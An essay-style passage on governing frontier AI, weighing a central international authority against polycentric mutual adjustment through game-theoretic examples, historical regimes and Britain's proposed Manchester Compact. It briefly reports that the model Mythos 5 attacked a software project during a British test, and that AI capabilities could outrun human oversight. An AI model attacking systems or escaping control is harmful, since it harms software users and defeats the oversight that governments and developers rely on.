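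The use of AI to build better AI shows why small steps need forethought. A developer can hand slightly more of its research to its models every month without any single month seeming decisive. AISI looked further ahead in a letter published on 30 November 2026. It said that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute can advise ministers and test the models it has access to, but it cannot stop a training run.

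### When policies pile up

Small steps also cause problems that grow over time. Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022) argue in *On democratic intelligence and failure* that small steps become even more valuable politically as power fragments and policies grow more complex. In practice, however, governments mostly add new policies to old ones. This gives officials more to implement and makes it harder for lawmakers to debate the substance and for scientists to communicate their evidence. Adam and colleagues consider these effects a threat to legitimate government.

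Part of the difficulty is that policies interact. Ten rules make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 200 make 19,900. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations. Most pairs never conflict, but a company or an official has to find out which ones do.

A central authority could merge or repeal some of these rules. But it might not, since announcing a new rule usually wins more credit than retiring an old one. The accumulation of rules is therefore a better argument for reviewing them all regularly than for giving one body the power to write them.

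### The case for one authority

A central authority is most useful when one careless developer can cause a disaster for everybody. Suppose six developers choose their own precautions, and each has an independent 10% chance of choosing badly. The chance that at least one of them chooses badly is

1 − 0.9⁶,

or about 47%. If one authority chooses for all six, and also has a 10% chance of choosing badly, the risk falls to 10%. The authority is no wiser than the developers, but it gives the group only one chance to go wrong. This advantage depends on every developer obeying.

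National authorities can't provide the same protection, because the effects of AI cross borders. A country can ban dangerous training on its own territory and still be harmed by a model that a company trained elsewhere. Mythos 5, an American model, attacked a software project during a British test, and such a project can have users in any country.

An authority can also change the incentives that drive a race by fining developers who hurry. As with a broken promise, the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain to deter them. A developer in the testing game gains 1 by hurrying, so if an authority has a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine must be more than 4. Fines under American state laws are far too small to meet this condition for companies that spend billions on computing. With the same chance of detection, New York's maximum fine of $3 million would deter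 only violations worth less than $750,000 to the company.

### An agency, a joint project or a treaty

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect AI projects above some level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Such a body depends heavily on its members. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material and report violations, but only states can punish a violator. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

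A joint project would go further by doing the most dangerous work itself. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that member states develop advanced AI only through a single multinational consortium and ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race among developers within those states, but it would leave no rival with the skill to test the consortium's models, the way OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's in 2025. Whoever controlled the consortium would also have enormous power.

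The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled the dangerous stages of production. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. Countries in a joint AI project would also have to agree on what the leading country must give up, and when.

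A treaty could instead limit training. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted one that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it would stop frontier training. Large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. But a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a run at the limit could achieve after five years what once took 32 times as much computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods, but such research is much harder to detect than a large data center.

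The companies themselves have asked for something looser. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reported in June that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards. Such a coalition could cover their own companies fairly quickly, but it would have no authority over the Chinese rivals that American companies fear will take their lead.

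### How an authority could fail

Independent choice is safer than central control if one well-controlled AI system would be enough to defend people against the others, because then only one developer has to get things right. If each decision-maker has a 10% chance of choosing badly, six developers choosing independently will all choose badly only once in a million cases, whereas one authority choosing for all of them will do so in 10% of cases. Real developers share many blind spots, so their chance of failing together is much higher than one in a million, but a rule that makes them all use the same method would raise it further.

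Nobody yet knows which safety methods will work. AISI wrote in its letter that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A central authority could order developers to wait for better techniques, but if it required them all to use one unproven technique, it might stop them from discovering a better one.

Authorities can also defer to the companies they oversee, or fail to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it had not used its strongest power when the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI authority would face similar pressures, since many people who can examine frontier models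 have worked for a developer or will later.

An authority with real power could also abuse it. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, the company could challenge the decision in court and keep selling to other customers. A developer in a dispute with a single world authority might have neither option. Smaller countries would also worry about abuse if the United States and China controlled that authority.

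*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international regimes and finds that efficiency and political power favour a central body. But such a body may be slow and brittle, and it is difficult to attract members while keeping the rules strict. For example, if ten developers are equally dangerous, a strict rule that halves the risk from four of them reduces total risk less than a weaker rule that cuts the risk from all ten by a quarter.

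Trade negotiations show how slow a large body can become. In 1947, about two dozen countries agreed on tariff cuts within months. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and eventually involved more than 120 countries, took over seven years. But separate regimes can work against each other. The international agreement to protect the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to adopt substitute gases that did not damage the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and its members did not agree to reduce those gases until 2016.

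Cihon and colleagues conclude that much depends on the design of the central body, and recommend watching whether a fragmented system organises itself or is "simply inadequate". This monitoring needs a deadline because a new institution takes time to build. If it would take five years, governments must recognise that the present system is inadequate at least five years before they need its replacement.

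### A common floor with variety above it

Governments can combine a common minimum rule with decisions left to developers. In the example of the six developers, suppose the authority sets minimum precautions and each developer adds its own. A developer is then unsafe only if both the minimum and its own precautions fail. If those failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer is unsafe is 10% of 47%, or about 4.7%, which is lower than under either system alone. The gain disappears if developers treat the minimum as sufficient and add nothing to it.

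A common floor is easiest to justify for precautions whose failure in one company could harm everyone. These include keeping agents inside test environments, protecting model weights from theft, reporting serious incidents quickly and getting approval before publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The case is much weaker for rules on how a hospital uses a chatbot, because the harm from a mistake is mostly local and other hospitals can learn from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each sector to decide which of its decisions count as consequential and to set its own standards of evidence above a common floor. They expect every sector to ask for an exception. A narrow floor would make such requests easier to refuse and add less to the accumulation of rules that worries Adam and colleagues.

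A central body can also organise communication without making decisions itself. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners and operators of each type of critical infrastructure through permanent channels for sharing information. Mengesha thinks AI needs something similar, because no single body has authority over everyone who would have to respond to an emergency.

### Who could stop what

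Rosenbacke and colleagues base their own proposal on polycentric governance. They ask laboratories, governments, investors and the organisations that use AI to act separately, each with its own means of pressure. The table shows what different centres could stop by acting alone.

| Centre | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **A frontier developer** | Its own training runs and releases | A rival's training runs and releases |
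| **A government** | Training and sales within its borders, if its law allows, and its own purchases | Training in another country |
| **Investors** | New money for a developer | The use of data centres the developer already has |
| **Hospitals, banks and other customers** | Their own use of a model | Training, or a developer's internal use of its models |
| **A cloud company** | Training on the machines it rents out | Training on a developer's own machines |
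| **An outside evaluator** | Usually nothing, though it can warn and publish | Anything the developer decides to continue |

Mutual adjustment is weakest when a developer runs a model only on its own machines to help build the next one. Customers and cloud companies have no part in this work, and a government can stop it only if it knows about it and has the legal power to act. Otherwise the developer alone decides whether to stop, and it may lose its lead if it does.

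Rosenbacke and colleagues hope customers will start a race to the top. A hospital has to defend its decisions to patients, so it should prefer a developer that can show who checked its model and who could have stopped it. This is plausible for products on sale, but customers have little influence over models that developers use only internally. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect investors to help, although they argue elsewhere in the paper that investors have already bet on speed. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

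They ask developers to begin by publishing information. Developers would later sign a contract that puts a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, whom the company could not dismiss. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the operation of agents outside a closed environment. These powers would take effect only once an agreed number of developers had signed.

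That last condition makes it much safer to sign first. In the testing game, if only one developer signs, the contract binds nobody and both get 2, the same as without it. If both sign and the supervisor does its job, both get 3. But a third developer who doesn't sign could still hurry and overtake them. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a developer facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad, and they think lasting oversight will need legislation.

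Their precedent is the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed the examination. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks relied on the clearing house to settle payments with one another. Frontier developers don't need one another in this way, so expulsion would hurt them far less. The contract would be stronger if cloud companies refused to rent machines to developers outside it, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. But some of the largest cloud companies are developers themselves or have invested in one.

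### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for common international principles on AI. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
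- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering its expertise to other countries. The announcement does not propose an international body to inspect or punish developers.

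Such a body would have faced strong opposition. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press other G20 members not to establish new oversight bodies for AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that within days all members had backed an approach that favours existing regulators, although they still differed over oversight and safety. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) noted that China and Russia were among them. The United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" when India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20's Johannesburg summit, according to Deccan Herald.

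The G20 Research Group records that the G20 agreed to an "AI Prosperity Compact", a set of voluntary objectives for preparing workers for AI. Voluntary principles can work when the parties mainly need to do things the same way. If AISI proposes a common format for incident reports, for example, governments that adopt it will have little reason to abandon it.

The first guardrail, keeping people in control, is much harder to secure without enforcement because it may require a developer to slow the automation of its own research. In the testing game, the expected fine is zero if a principle has no penalty, so a developer still gains by hurrying. Independent checks are somewhat easier to secure, since some developers have already let in outside evaluators, but a developer can limit what the evaluators see and keep working if they object. The fourth guardrail will probably attract the widest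 support because governments can all endorse it while disagreeing about who the bad actors are.

National law could supply the missing penalties. The Basel Committee, which brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, offers a model. It cannot give orders to a bank, but national supervisors can apply the standards it agrees on. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, reports that Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown could rely on supervisors in the main financial centres who already had powers over banks, but few governments have anything comparable for frontier AI.

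Burnham also wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for such a law, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. Waiting may help Britain avoid rules that conflict with other countries', but it means Britain is asking others to accept guardrails it can't yet fully enforce at home.

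G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and The Straits Times reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long. AISI's standards could be useful sooner, because they would give developers and governments something specific to adopt or refuse. If a developer delays a training run or a release because of the compact while its rivals carry on, that will show the compact has real force.

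### Conditions for choosing

Neither a central authority nor mutual adjustment will achieve much if even an inspector cannot see what developers are doing, or if every party cares only about its lead over the others. Otherwise, five conditions help decide which would do better.

| Condition | Favours mutual adjustment when | Favours a central authority when | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
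| **Number of actors** | There are few enough to bargain, or they seldom affect one another | There are many, and any one of them can harm everybody | A few leaders, with others some months behind |
| **Reversibility** | People can repair an error after they notice it | An error is permanent, so somebody must approve the step beforehand | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not weights it has published |
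| **Visibility** | The parties can see and answer one another's moves | Only an inspector with special access can see them | Rivals can examine released models, but see little of training and internal use |
| **Shared interest** | Everyone gains by matching the others | Everyone would gain from a limit, but each gains more by breaking it | Developers share an interest in common formats but compete over training |
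| **Ability to enforce** | No authority can make the strongest parties obey, but they can respond to one another | An authority can detect violations and make them cost more than they gain | Some governments can penalise developers, but none can reach all of them |
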